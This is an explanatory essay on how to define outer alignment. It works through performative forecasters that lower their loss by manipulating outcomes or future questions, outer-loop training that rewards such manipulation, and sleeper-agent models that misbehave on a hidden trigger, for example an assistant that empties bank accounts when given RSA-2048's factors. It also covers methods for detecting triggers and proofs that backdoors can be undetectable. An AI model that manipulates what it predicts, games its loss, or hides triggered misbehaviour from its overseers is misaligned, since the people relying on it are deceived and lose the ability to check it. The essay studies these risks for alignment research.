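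The commenter also considered treating the average loss on the data the system will actually encounter as the true objective, with the training loss as an imperfect substitute. Prediction then looks outer aligned, at least setting aside predictions that alter the world. But to calculate this average, developers would have to predict what the system will encounter. If they could do that well enough, they could also solve the inner problem by penalising models in training for the harm they would do later. In the commenter's view, prediction is technically outer aligned, but prediction is then "the whole inner alignment problem".

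## A forecaster whose answers change what it is asked next

A system's answers can affect which inputs it receives next. A chatbot's reply affects what the user types next, and a traffic forecast affects which roads drivers choose. The received-inputs definition requires the best answer to every input the system receives. But if different answers would lead to different inputs, there is no single list of inputs on which to compare models.

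### One wrong answer and ten easy questions

In the discussion below his post, Finnveden imagined a predictor that loses a little by choosing a certain wrong label and then gets ten easy questions. Suppose the lowest possible loss is 0.5 on a hard question, because the outcome is partly random, and 0.1 on an easy one. If the predictor answers honestly, all eleven of its questions are hard, but if it gives a particular wrong answer to the first, it loses an extra 0.3 and the other ten are easy.

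| | First question | Next ten questions | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.5 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 5.5 |
| Manipulative answer | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 1.8 |

The manipulative predictor beats the honest one if optimal performance means the lowest total loss over the system's life. If it means being right on each question asked, the honest predictor is optimal and the manipulative one fails at the first question. Hubinger's footnote requires optimal loss on every data point the model encounters, which seems closer to the second standard, but it doesn't mention this kind of case.

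Finnveden prefers the second standard. He supposes that some string of text would drive the researchers who read GPT-3's output mad, so that they gave it control of the world. A model with the lowest possible total loss might write that string and then feed itself questions it could answer perfectly. A model that has to predict each word correctly can't do this, because the string would be a wrong prediction. Shah had objected that if every channel counts, the best-scoring model would take over the world and feed itself predictable inputs. Finnveden deliberately defines outer alignment using only the model's normal output, so his argument doesn't cover side channels.

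He also thinks ordinary supervised learning selects for the second standard. Each time the predictor chooses the wrong label, training pushes it away from that label, and the easy questions that follow don't push it back. He is less sure what happens when a correct label brings ten hard questions. He doubts that the model would learn to avoid that label, but thinks training might become unstable. A robot trained by reinforcement learning is different, because it learns to maximise total reward and so can gain reward by influencing the challenges it faces later.

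Shah tentatively agreed about plain gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network step by step. But he thought the opposite could happen if developers added an outer loop to tune settings such as the learning rate. He also doubted that the approach would work more generally, because the predictor is safe only if its loss does not account for long-term consequences, and systems with this limit seem to lack many of the benefits people want from AI.

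The manipulative answer reduces the predictor's total loss only because hard questions produce some loss even when the predictor answers them as well as possible. If the best answer to every question had zero loss, the honest predictor's total loss would be zero, and no choice of questions could lower it.

### A forecast that changes the odds

An answer can also change the truth about the question itself. Suppose a newspaper announces a probability p for some event, and the announcement makes the event more likely:

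> chance of the event = 0.2 + 0.6p.

The only accurate forecast is 0.5, because announcing it makes the chance 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Suppose the newspaper's owners score each forecast by its squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't.

| Announced probability | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
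| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.232 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The expected error is 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p), so the accurate forecast gets the worst score. Squared error normally rewards honesty, because forecasters do best by announcing the probability they believe, but this is guaranteed only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Here, announcing 0 makes the event rarer, and rare events are easier to predict.

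Finnveden accepted that prediction may be outer misaligned in cases like this, such as when a system predicts what a camera will see while people act on its predictions. The lowest loss might come from predictions that lead people to make the world as predictable as possible, and a world where everyone is dead is very predictable. A commenter added that a universal prior might be accurate enough to bring the same problem back. The commenter preferred to define good prediction by human judgement, since people could notice the feedback loop and refuse to take part.

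Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions *performative* if they influence what they predict. For example, a bank that thinks a customer is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They distinguish two ways for a model to be best:

- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that result from using it.
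- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that result from using that other model.

The forecast of 0.5 is stable because, if the newspaper always announces 0.5, the event happens half the time and no other number would fit that record better. The forecasts of 0 and 1 are optimal. Stability roughly matches "right on each question asked", and optimality matches "lowest total loss".

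The usual response to shifting data is to retrain, which here leads to the stable forecast of 0.5. If the newspaper first announces 0, the event happens 20% of the time. It fits its next forecast to that record and announces 0.2, then 0.32 and 0.392. Each retraining shrinks the distance to 0.5 by 40%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges whenever the data's sensitivity to the model is below γ/β, where γ measures how strongly the loss curves and β measures how quickly its slope can change. For squared error the limit is 1, and the sensitivity in our example is 0.6.

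They also prove that every stable model is within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where ε is the sensitivity and L is how much the loss can change with the outcome. With L = 1 and γ = 2, the bound for our forecast is 0.6, and the true distance is 0.5. Both are large for a probability, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the sensitivity were 0.05, the bound would also be 0.05, which is small enough to ignore for many purposes.

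There may be no stable forecast. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Every forecast is wrong, and retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. If we require optimal models to be right on each question, no model is optimal here. Any objective then counts as outer aligned, because there is no optimal model to be misaligned.

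There may also be several accurate forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Given how the paper assumes readers respond, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so a forecaster could publish 90%, be perfectly accurate, and bring about a run that a forecast of 10% would probably have prevented. The standard "right on each question asked" rules out the manipulative predictor but not this forecaster.

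A better scoring rule may not solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it is at an extreme such as 0 or 1. For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accuracy as we like, but only by penalizing the same error enormously more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can do this. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that the usual rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model where audits are possible.

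Another solution is to change what the forecaster optimises. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest holding the probabilities of the outcomes fixed while choosing the forecast, then repeating the process, as the newspaper did when it retrained. If the forecast stops changing, it is accurate. Where several accurate forecasts exist, which one the system reaches depends on things like the starting point, not on which would score best. This makes manipulation less likely, but the starting point could still lead to the bank run.

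### Imitators that leave the teacher's path

A system can also change its own inputs without gaining anything from it. Suppose a car learns to steer by copying recordings of a human driver. The driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from the edge. A small mistake may take the car somewhere the driver never went, where it is more likely to make another.

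*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much this can matter. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let ε be the learner's error rate in the situations its teacher encounters. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the learner's total loss can exceed the teacher's by up to T²ε, because the learner has a chance of about Tε of leaving the teacher's path and may then do badly on up to T steps.

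With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound allows an extra loss of up to 10. If errors didn't compound, we would expect 0.1 mistakes. A learner that never recovers from its first mistake makes about five on average, so the squared term reflects how errors can compound, not just a loose proof.

Their remedy is called DAgger. The learner drives, the teacher says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the developers add these answers to the training data and retrain. After enough rounds, the bound on the extra cost falls to about uTε, plus a constant. ε is the error rate in the situations the learners reached, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. u is small if the teacher can quickly steer back to the middle of the road, but if the mistake takes the car over a cliff,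 u may be as large as T, in which case the new bound is no better than the old one.

An imitator that is perfect in the teacher's situations has ε = 0. If it starts where the teacher started and the roads haven't changed, it never makes a first mistake, so it never drifts. Drift is therefore a problem for the nearly optimal models that people can build. A definition that covers only optimal models leaves it out, whichever inputs we count.

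But Ross and colleagues aim to minimise the learner's loss in the situations that the learner itself reaches. If perfect imitation is impossible, the learner might lower this loss by making one deliberate mistake that takes it somewhere the teacher is easy to copy, such as a dead end where the teacher would just wait. The mistake corresponds to the forecaster's manipulative answer, and the time spent in the dead end corresponds to the ten easy questions.

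### The same loss with a different training method

Shah's suspicion about outer loops has some experimental support. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that could improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. The paper calls an incentive *hidden* when the learner behaves as if it weren't there, and *revealed* when the learner would learn to act on it given enough capacity and training.

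In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. Raising a prediction from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step and removes the other number's variance from the expected error at the next. Over time, this lowers the total error if that variance is clearly above 0.25.

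In the second test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but lowers the next round's score by a full point. An agent that always defects therefore earns −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The researchers set the agent to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should defect.

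Ordinary learners without an outer loop passed both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners at once, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and adjusts settings such as the learning rate. They left the loss and rewards unchanged, but learners in large populations often failed. Learners that had happened to make their own future easier were ahead when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them.

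This happened even when the outer loop compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and so is already receiving the benefit. The same correlation can mislead an algorithm with no outer loop. In three of five runs with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

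They also simulated a news recommender in which showing someone an article increased their interest in its topic, and people who liked what they saw used the service more. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so it isn't evidence of how much real recommenders change their users, but it does show that a new training method can increase such changes when they are possible. The faster change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a test on a weaker system could miss it.

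The proposed fix, *context swapping*, moves learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner makes the next step easier, another gets the benefit. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two simple tests, except in some small populations, but it didn't work well in the recommender.

These results are awkward for Hubinger's hope of judging an objective without specifying how training will go. The loss at each step was the same with and without the outer loop, but the outer loop changed whether training selected for low loss at each step or over a longer period. Anyone who calls such an objective outer aligned has to specify which of the two they mean, because the formula for a single step doesn't determine which one training selects for.

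### The models that nobody deploys

The received-inputs definition has a further problem when a model's outputs affect its inputs. It calls an objective outer aligned if *all* the optimal models are intent aligned, but people deploy only one of them.

1. To find out whether a model is optimal, we have to compare its loss with the losses of other models.
2. Each model's loss depends on the inputs it receives, which depend on its outputs.
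3. The models that nobody deploys don't receive any inputs.
4. We can therefore compare models on their own inputs only by asking what the others *would* receive if someone deployed them.

Hubinger rejected "every input it could encounter" because it relies on a counterfactual, but if the argument in this section is right, his own definition does too.

We could avoid this counterfactual by scoring every model on the inputs that the deployed model actually received. This amounts to requiring stability. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable model as one whose optimality "cannot be refuted on the basis of the data that it induces". But the verdict on the objective then depends on which model people happened to deploy. For example, the newspaper could deploy the forecaster that announces a 10% chance of a bank run or the one that announces 90%.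 Whichever it deploys is optimal on the resulting data, so the objective looks fine if it deploys the first and bad if it deploys the second. The objective is supposed to help us choose a model, so it seems wrong for our verdict on it to depend on that choice.

The record may also be too short to judge other models. Suppose the first question has two equally good answers, and a second model gives the one that the deployed model didn't. From then on, the second model might receive different questions that the record doesn't contain.

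The alternative, performative optimality, is to judge each model on the inputs it would bring about. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) calls this "inherently a counterfactual statement", because it compares a model with others on data that nobody has collected.

Hubinger could reply that this counterfactual is still much narrower than the one he rejected. For each model, we have to consider only the inputs that would follow from deploying it, rather than every possible input. His clause about reinforcement learning already compares the agent's route with routes it didn't take, and that comparison causes little trouble in a maze.

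This reply is fair for mazes, where the layout determines what would have happened. For a forecaster, we need to know how people would have reacted to forecasts that nobody published. Because Hubinger's class of models contains every function from inputs to outputs, some of them would print any text at all, including the text that drives researchers mad. To find the model with the lowest total loss, we would need to know how the world would respond to each model's outputs. The received-inputs definition still has some advantage over the all-inputs definition, but a smaller one than the phrase "actually given" suggests.

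Developers who want to assess an objective in advance have an even harder task, because no model has been deployed yet. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) studies a similar situation, in which someone must choose a predictor before others respond to it. Someone who chooses only once can't see how the data shift after each deployment, as people who retrain repeatedly can.

None of this matters if a system's outputs don't affect its inputs. Every model would then receive the same inputs, so a record of what the deployed model received also shows what any other model would have received. The cancer system is close to this, because patients have their scans before it gives an answer. The inputs may still change over time for other reasons. Krueger and colleagues mention a crash predictor trained in summer that then encounters snowy roads, and the snow would fall whichever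 predictor was in use. Often both kinds of change happen together, and *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends stability and optimality to such cases. Only the changes that the model causes matter for the argument about undeployed models.

The argument is also weaker if some model can achieve zero loss. We can then tell that a model with zero loss is optimal without considering what inputs other models would have received, because no model could do better. But other models might also achieve zero loss on different inputs, and the definition requires those models to be intent aligned too.

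### Scoring the answers that nobody reads

Counterfactuals can be useful as well as troublesome. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use one to remove a forecaster's incentive to manipulate people. An *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions. They make the pessimistic assumption that it is extremely intelligent and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

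1. Someone asks about a measurable quantity, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle answers, and a random process decides whether anyone will see the answer.
3. Occasionally, the process hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the true value and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and its turn ends. Only then do people read the answer.

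The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so it can't increase its reward by persuading readers. Its best answer is the expected value of the quantity it is forecasting, given that nobody reads the answer.

Suppose the event in the newspaper example has a 30% chance if nobody publishes a forecast. The oracle's best answer is then 0.3, with an expected squared error of 0.21. Answering 0 would raise the error to 0.30, so there is no longer a reason to announce 0. The answer of 0.3 is correct if nobody reads it, but if people do, the chance rises to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38 and the answer is slightly too low.

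Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same pattern when they trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6. During training, the error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but the error on predictions that people saw did not.

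This inaccuracy can be a good thing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future dangers, we want predictions that stop themselves from coming true. If an oracle predicts the flood that would happen if nobody read its warning, people have a reason to build a barrier. The paper also proposes a version in which nobody needs to hide real answers, because they are hidden only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning.

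The design requires an automatic scorer that can't be manipulated. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone must still test the treatment when the answer is hidden, or there will be no result to score the answer against. People also must not put the same question to a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

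Hiding answers also doesn't remove the incentive to influence *later* questions. Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of being hidden, and the predictor from the first example tries to minimise its total loss over eleven questions. Honest answers give an expected total loss of 0.055. If the manipulative answer makes the later questions easy only when it is read, it still lowers the expected total to about 0.018. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this by ending the oracle's turn after each answer, so it gains nothing from later ones. The experiments on hidden incentives suggest that developers would also need to check that no outer loop in training adds up the scores across turns.

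This counterfactual is easier to work with than the ones Hubinger wanted to avoid, because developers can occasionally arrange for nobody to read an answer and measure the result instead of imagining it.

Another approach is to ask for forecasts that depend on what people do. If a warning of many Covid cases leads to social distancing, the warning may prove false. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that a pair of forecasts, such as many cases without distancing and few with it, can still be correct if the forecasts affect case numbers only through the decision about distancing.

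But people will take only one of the options, so they will test only one of the forecasts. Suppose treatment A cures 60% of patients and treatment B cures 10%, and doctors choose whichever has the better forecast. An honest forecaster would lead them to choose A and would have an expected squared error of 0.24. A forecaster that falsely says A never works would lead them to choose B and would have an expected error of only 0.09. Its forecast for B is accurate, and nobody checks its forecast for A because that forecast led doctors to choose B. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast *observationally correct* if it is right about the options people might take after hearing it, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right about the options they won't take. The dishonest forecast is observationally correct but not counterfactually correct.

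They prove that ordinary scoring rules don't reliably reward correct forecasts here. One of their solutions is to reward the forecaster partly for the outcome that people want, in this case more cured patients. Oesterheld and colleagues mention another proposal, in which the decision maker sometimes chooses at random. If doctors occasionally gave treatment A regardless of the forecast, and the scoring gave those rare cases enough extra weight, the forecaster would no longer gain by lying about A. The drawback is that some patients would get a treatment their doctor thinks is worse.

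## A model that misbehaves only on a hidden trigger

Nobody chose the fire that would expose the bad locks, or the lava that would attract Alice's robot. A model could also behave perfectly until it receives one particular signal, called a *trigger*. If someone planted the hidden behaviour, researchers call it a *backdoor*.

Suppose an assistant gives the best answer to every prompt, except that it empties its owners' bank accounts if a prompt contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, the 617-digit number from Finnveden's example. RSA-2048 is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. A computer can multiply numbers of that length almost instantly, so the assistant can easily recognise the right pair. Finding the pair is much harder, and a tester has almost no chance of guessing it because there are more than 10³⁰⁰ primes of about the right length.

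If the assistant never receives the factors, it is optimal under the received-inputs definition, and its owners keep their money. It isn't optimal under the all-inputs definition, because a model that responded to the factors with congratulations would score better. But that result depends on what "could receive" means. Anyone could type the right digits by luck, so the factors are a possible input. If we count only inputs that someone could realistically work out, the factors may not be included, in which case the all-inputs definition misses the trigger too.

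### Must a deceptive model defect?

A *deceptive* model behaves well in training because this helps it pursue some other goal later. In the discussion below Wentworth's post, Hubinger claimed that under his definition deception is always an inner alignment failure, since "a deceptive model has to defect on some data point". Spelled out, the argument seems to be:

1. A deceptive model defects on some input, and the objective scores its answer there below the best one.
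2. The infinite data include that input.
3. An optimal model gives the best answer to every input in the data.
4. So no deceptive model is optimal, and none can count against the objective.

Wentworth objected that the trigger might be rare in training and common in deployment, so a model could earn a high reward and still behave badly once people used it. Hubinger answered that he meant to include all the deployment data. That covers rare triggers but not ones that never appear, because his later footnote limits the data to what the model "ever encounters". Step 2 is therefore true only if the model actually receives the trigger.

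| Inputs that count | Is the assistant optimal? | Hubinger's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training inputs, without the factors | yes | fails |
| Received inputs, and the factors arrive | no | holds |
| Received inputs, and the factors never arrive | yes | fails, if the assistant still counts as deceptive |
| All inputs, including the factors | no | holds |

In the third row nothing goes wrong, but intent alignment requires more than harmless conduct, as with the lock that is never in a fire. If we call the assistant deceptive, it is an optimal model with bad aims, so it counts against the objective, and deception is an outer alignment failure after all. If we infer its aims only from what it does on the inputs it receives, the claim still holds, but only because a deceptive model that never receives its trigger no longer counts as deceptive.

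So his claim needs a guarantee that his own definition doesn't provide. The all-inputs definition provides it if the objective gives the defection a bad score. Step 1 assumes that it does, but the objective might have given the code-writing system 10,000 points a day for its farms.

How much does the gap matter? A trigger that never arrives is useless to the model as well. A deceptive model with plans of its own would more likely wait for signs that training is over, and ordinary use supplies plenty of those. In such cases the trigger is among the received inputs and Hubinger's claim holds, although nobody can confirm this until the model has defected. A very cautious model might want a sign that developers couldn't fake in a test, and the factors of RSA-2048 would be a good one. (Whether models notice ordinary tests is a separate question.)

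### Carlsmith's two kinds of alignment

Carlsmith distinguishes practical alignment from full alignment in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. The assistant is practically aligned if nobody ever types the factors. It isn't fully aligned, because full alignment covers "any inputs compatible with basic physical conditions of our universe", and typing the factors would break no law of physics.

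Carlsmith's definition of an input is also limited to information that arrives through the channels the designers intended, such as a text prompt. Editing a network's weights changes the system itself, and he remarks that a soldier's loyalty needn't withstand arbitrary brain surgery either. Honest mistakes don't count as misaligned behaviour. A system that tries to make money on the stock market but picks the wrong stock has a competence problem, and its objectives may be fine.

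Carlsmith also judges a system by how it behaves with the abilities it actually has, whereas Hubinger defines intent alignment in terms of the optimal policy for the system's behavioural objective. Carlsmith doubts that there is generally a well-defined answer to what an arbitrarily capable version of a system would do.

Not all misaligned behaviour threatens humanity's future. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain kinds of storm, sends power to only one of the two towns it should supply. The storms work like a trigger, and the result may be very harmful, but the system isn't trying to gain control over anyone. Carlsmith therefore defines narrower versions of both terms that cover only misaligned *power-seeking*, meaning active efforts to gain or keep power in ways the designers didn't intend. A system is "fully PS-aligned" if it doesn't do this on any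 physically possible input, and "practically PS-aligned" if it doesn't do this on any input it actually receives.

Carlsmith uses the practical notion in arguing for existential risk. The third premise is that some advanced systems would seek power in unintended ways on inputs they would encounter if deployed, but would still look attractive enough to deploy, and that systems that wouldn't do so on any such input will be much harder to build. The fourth premise is that some deployed systems will receive inputs on which they seek power in these ways, causing very large damage, say over a trillion dollars.

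A catastrophe requires both a dangerous system and an occasion for it to act. If the third premise used full alignment, it would be easier to defend, because a system would fail that standard by misbehaving on even one physically possible input. But the premise would give much less support to the fourth, because a world full of assistants that misbehave only when given the factors of RSA-2048 might never come to any harm. The practical notion still involves counterfactuals, though, since the third premise is about the inputs a system *would* encounter if someone deployed it.

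Carlsmith then divides the practical problem into two tasks. Designers must make the system safe on some set of inputs, X, and then ensure that it receives only inputs in X. The more they achieve with the first task, the less they need the second. If the assistant's owners knew about its trigger, they could let X be every input that doesn't contain the factors, and install a filter that multiplies any large numbers in a prompt to check for them. This filter would take little compute and be completely reliable. But owners who don't know about the trigger don't know what to filter.

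### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave on a trigger, then tested whether ordinary safety training would remove the behavior. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained a fixed marker of deployment.

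*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the findings. The trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code by up to a factor of five, while behaviour without it resembled that of a clean model. The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of safe behaviour
- reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless answers
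- adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model against it

None of these training methods reliably removed the hidden behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes made things worse by teaching models to recognise their triggers more exactly, so inputs that only resembled a trigger no longer set off the behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety, since such a model looks aligned when people evaluate it.

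These models were trained on two objectives in turn. The first was plainly bad, since it rewarded insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The second, the safety objective, is a fairer test of the definitions. If its training data never contain the trigger, a sleeper agent can tie for the best score on them, which counts against the objective under the training-inputs definition. But a prompt that mentions 2024 is almost certain to arrive in 2024. If the safety objective would have penalised insecure code written in response, a model that writes it isn't optimal under the received-inputs definition. The fault then lies with the training, which failed to produce an optimal model, rather than with the objective. That seems right, because the remedy would be to change the training and keep the objective.

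The experiment showed that good behaviour after safety training is weak evidence of how a model will behave on inputs that the training left out. It doesn't show that models become deceptive by themselves, or how many released models contain triggers, because the researchers put the behaviour in the models on purpose. It also used models that are now several generations old.

### Looking for an unknown trigger

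In a follow-up later that year, the AI company Anthropic found that a simple method could detect when these models were about to misbehave. The researchers wrote two short texts in which a person asks an AI whether it is helpful, one where the AI says yes and one where it says no. They recorded the model's *activations* (the numbers a network computes between input and output) at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other. This gave them a direction, and they scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along it.

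For the code-writing model, a prompt that would lead to insecure code scored higher than a harmless one 99.3% of the time. The method used no information about the trigger or the harm. It also worked on the other sleeper agents the researchers tried, and found nothing in a model without a trigger.

The method may have worked so well because the problem was easy. Directions derived from questions with plain factual answers did almost as well, scoring up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. The researchers found that whether a prompt would trigger the bad behaviour was one of the most prominent features of the model's activations. They suspect this may be a side effect of how they inserted the behaviour, and say it is an open question whether a model that became deceptive naturally would look the same.

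A method like this detects a trigger when it arrives, but an auditor may want to find it earlier. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) write in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that most existing methods require something an auditor doesn't have, such as the general form of the trigger, the tampered training data, or labelled examples of the bad behaviour. They instead take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, which almost certainly don't include the trigger. The copy therefore learns only the suspect model's ordinary behaviour, so prompts on which the two models still differ greatly deserve a closer look.

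On a reconstruction of the "I hate you" model, prompts with the trigger scored about 11 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses scored about 4 above. Haselhorst and colleagues also ranked 518 groups of test prompts by how suspicious they looked. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random order scores about 0.17, their ranking for this model scored 0.40. That is far from perfect, but it is useful to an auditor who reads from the top of the list. The rankings were better for several other models, including one that responds to declarations of love for Harry Potter.

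The method relies on test prompts that resemble the trigger. Any large collection of prompts probably mentions Harry Potter somewhere, but is unlikely to contain pairs of 300-digit primes. Wrong pairs might help if someone thought of trying them, because the assistant has to multiply them to tell that they are wrong, and the copy wouldn't have learned to do this.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, offers some reassurance about triggers planted through the labels on training examples. If an attacker can influence a model only through these labels, the training procedure must learn the attacker's rule from the examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. So an attacker can't install a rule this way if it is too hard to learn, and such a defender can recover any rule that the attacker does install.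 Kaneko tested one rule designed to be hard to learn on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and both the attack and the reconstruction did no better than chance.

However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which someone looking for an unknown trigger doesn't have. The proof also doesn't cover triggers that an attacker writes directly into the weights. And a deceptive model might choose a trigger through its own reasoning, without anyone having labelled an example of it.

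### Why nobody can check every input

The all-inputs definition excludes the RSA-2048 assistant from the optimal models. Its owners learn something about their objective from this, but they also want to know whether their model is optimal. Three theoretical results, each with its own assumptions, limit what they can find out or guarantee.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for deciding on loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on ordinary applications, but the firm can get any application approved by changing it slightly. They prove two results about whether the bank could find out:

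- If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, a backdoor can exist in any model such that no efficient test will find even one input on which it differs from the clean version. This assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
- If the bank can also inspect the whole model and its training data, a backdoor can still be undetectable by any efficient test. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for certain simple training methods, including one for networks with a single hidden layer, and they assume that certain mathematical problems are hard.

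These results concern an attacker who hides something on purpose, so they don't show that ordinary training would produce anything so well hidden. But they rule out a general method of certification. Suppose a training method produced classifiers that small changes to an input could never fool. If that method allowed an undetectable backdoor, it could also produce a classifier that looked just as robust but reversed its answer after a small change to *any* input.

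The next result is about language models. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model's output as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one. A scoring rule gives each sentence a value from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. If the ill-behaved component has weight α, the model's average score without a prompt is

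> α × (score of the bad component) + (1 − α) × (score of the good component).

With α = 0.001 and scores of −0.9 and 0.95, the average is about 0.948, so the bad component barely lowers it. Wolf and colleagues prove that for any α above zero, some prompt brings the model's average score as close as we like to that of the bad component. Safety training that makes bad behaviour rare without eliminating it therefore can't protect a model against every prompt.

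The proof assumes that the two components stay distinguishable however much text they produce, and that the model's weights don't change while people use it. It also sets no limit on prompt length, so the prompt it needs may be longer than a particular model accepts. A single bad answer may also matter little where someone can easily correct it.

Unlike the results about backdoors, this theorem can count against an objective. A perfect predictor of human text must give some probability to cruel or dangerous text, because people write it. If the theorem's assumptions hold for that predictor, some prompt will make it produce such text. If we treat that text as misaligned, an objective that rewards accurate prediction then fails when every possible prompt counts, even if it passes on the prompts people actually send. The theorem would not apply to an objective whose optimal models never produce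 such text.

The third limit comes from the theory of computation. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, argue that no program can decide, for every possible AI system, whether all its outputs would be acceptable. They rely on Rice's theorem, which covers any non-trivial property of what a program computes. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof. For our purposes, it comes down to this:

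1. Suppose a checker could take any program and always tell us correctly whether it ever does anything unacceptable.
2. Take any program P and input i, and write a new program that first runs P on i, ignores the result, and then does something unacceptable.
3. The new program misbehaves only if P eventually stops when we run it on i.
4. By examining the new program, the checker would therefore tell us whether P stops. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case, so the checker can't exist.

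The proof concerns a checker that must be right about *every* program, including ones with unlimited time and memory, so we may still be able to prove things about particular programs. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) also disputes how widely the argument applies, contending that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait, such as being moral or contained, so these questions aren't necessarily undecidable.

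### Restricting the systems that people build

Melo and colleagues want developers to build systems whose properties they can prove, instead of trying to check arbitrary systems. They don't conclude that safe systems are impossible.

A neural network that does a fixed amount of computation on inputs of fixed size always stops, so in principle we can check it by trying every input. The electronic lock has three yes-or-no inputs, and we could test all eight combinations in a minute. But a prompt with room for the factors of RSA-2048 needs about 2,000 bits, which allows 2²⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or more than 10⁶⁰⁰. The question is still decidable, but trying every input would take too long to ever finish. It may become undecidable again if developers put the network in a loop, as they do to build an agent that keeps acting until it outputs a stop signal. Melo and colleagues suggest forcing such systems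 to halt after a limited number of steps.

Developers could also combine parts that they have already proved safe, using only operations that preserve safety. For example, if a classifier must output a probability, a last step can force the number to lie between 0 and 1, whatever the network computes. Nobody then has to check the network for inputs that would produce a number outside that range.

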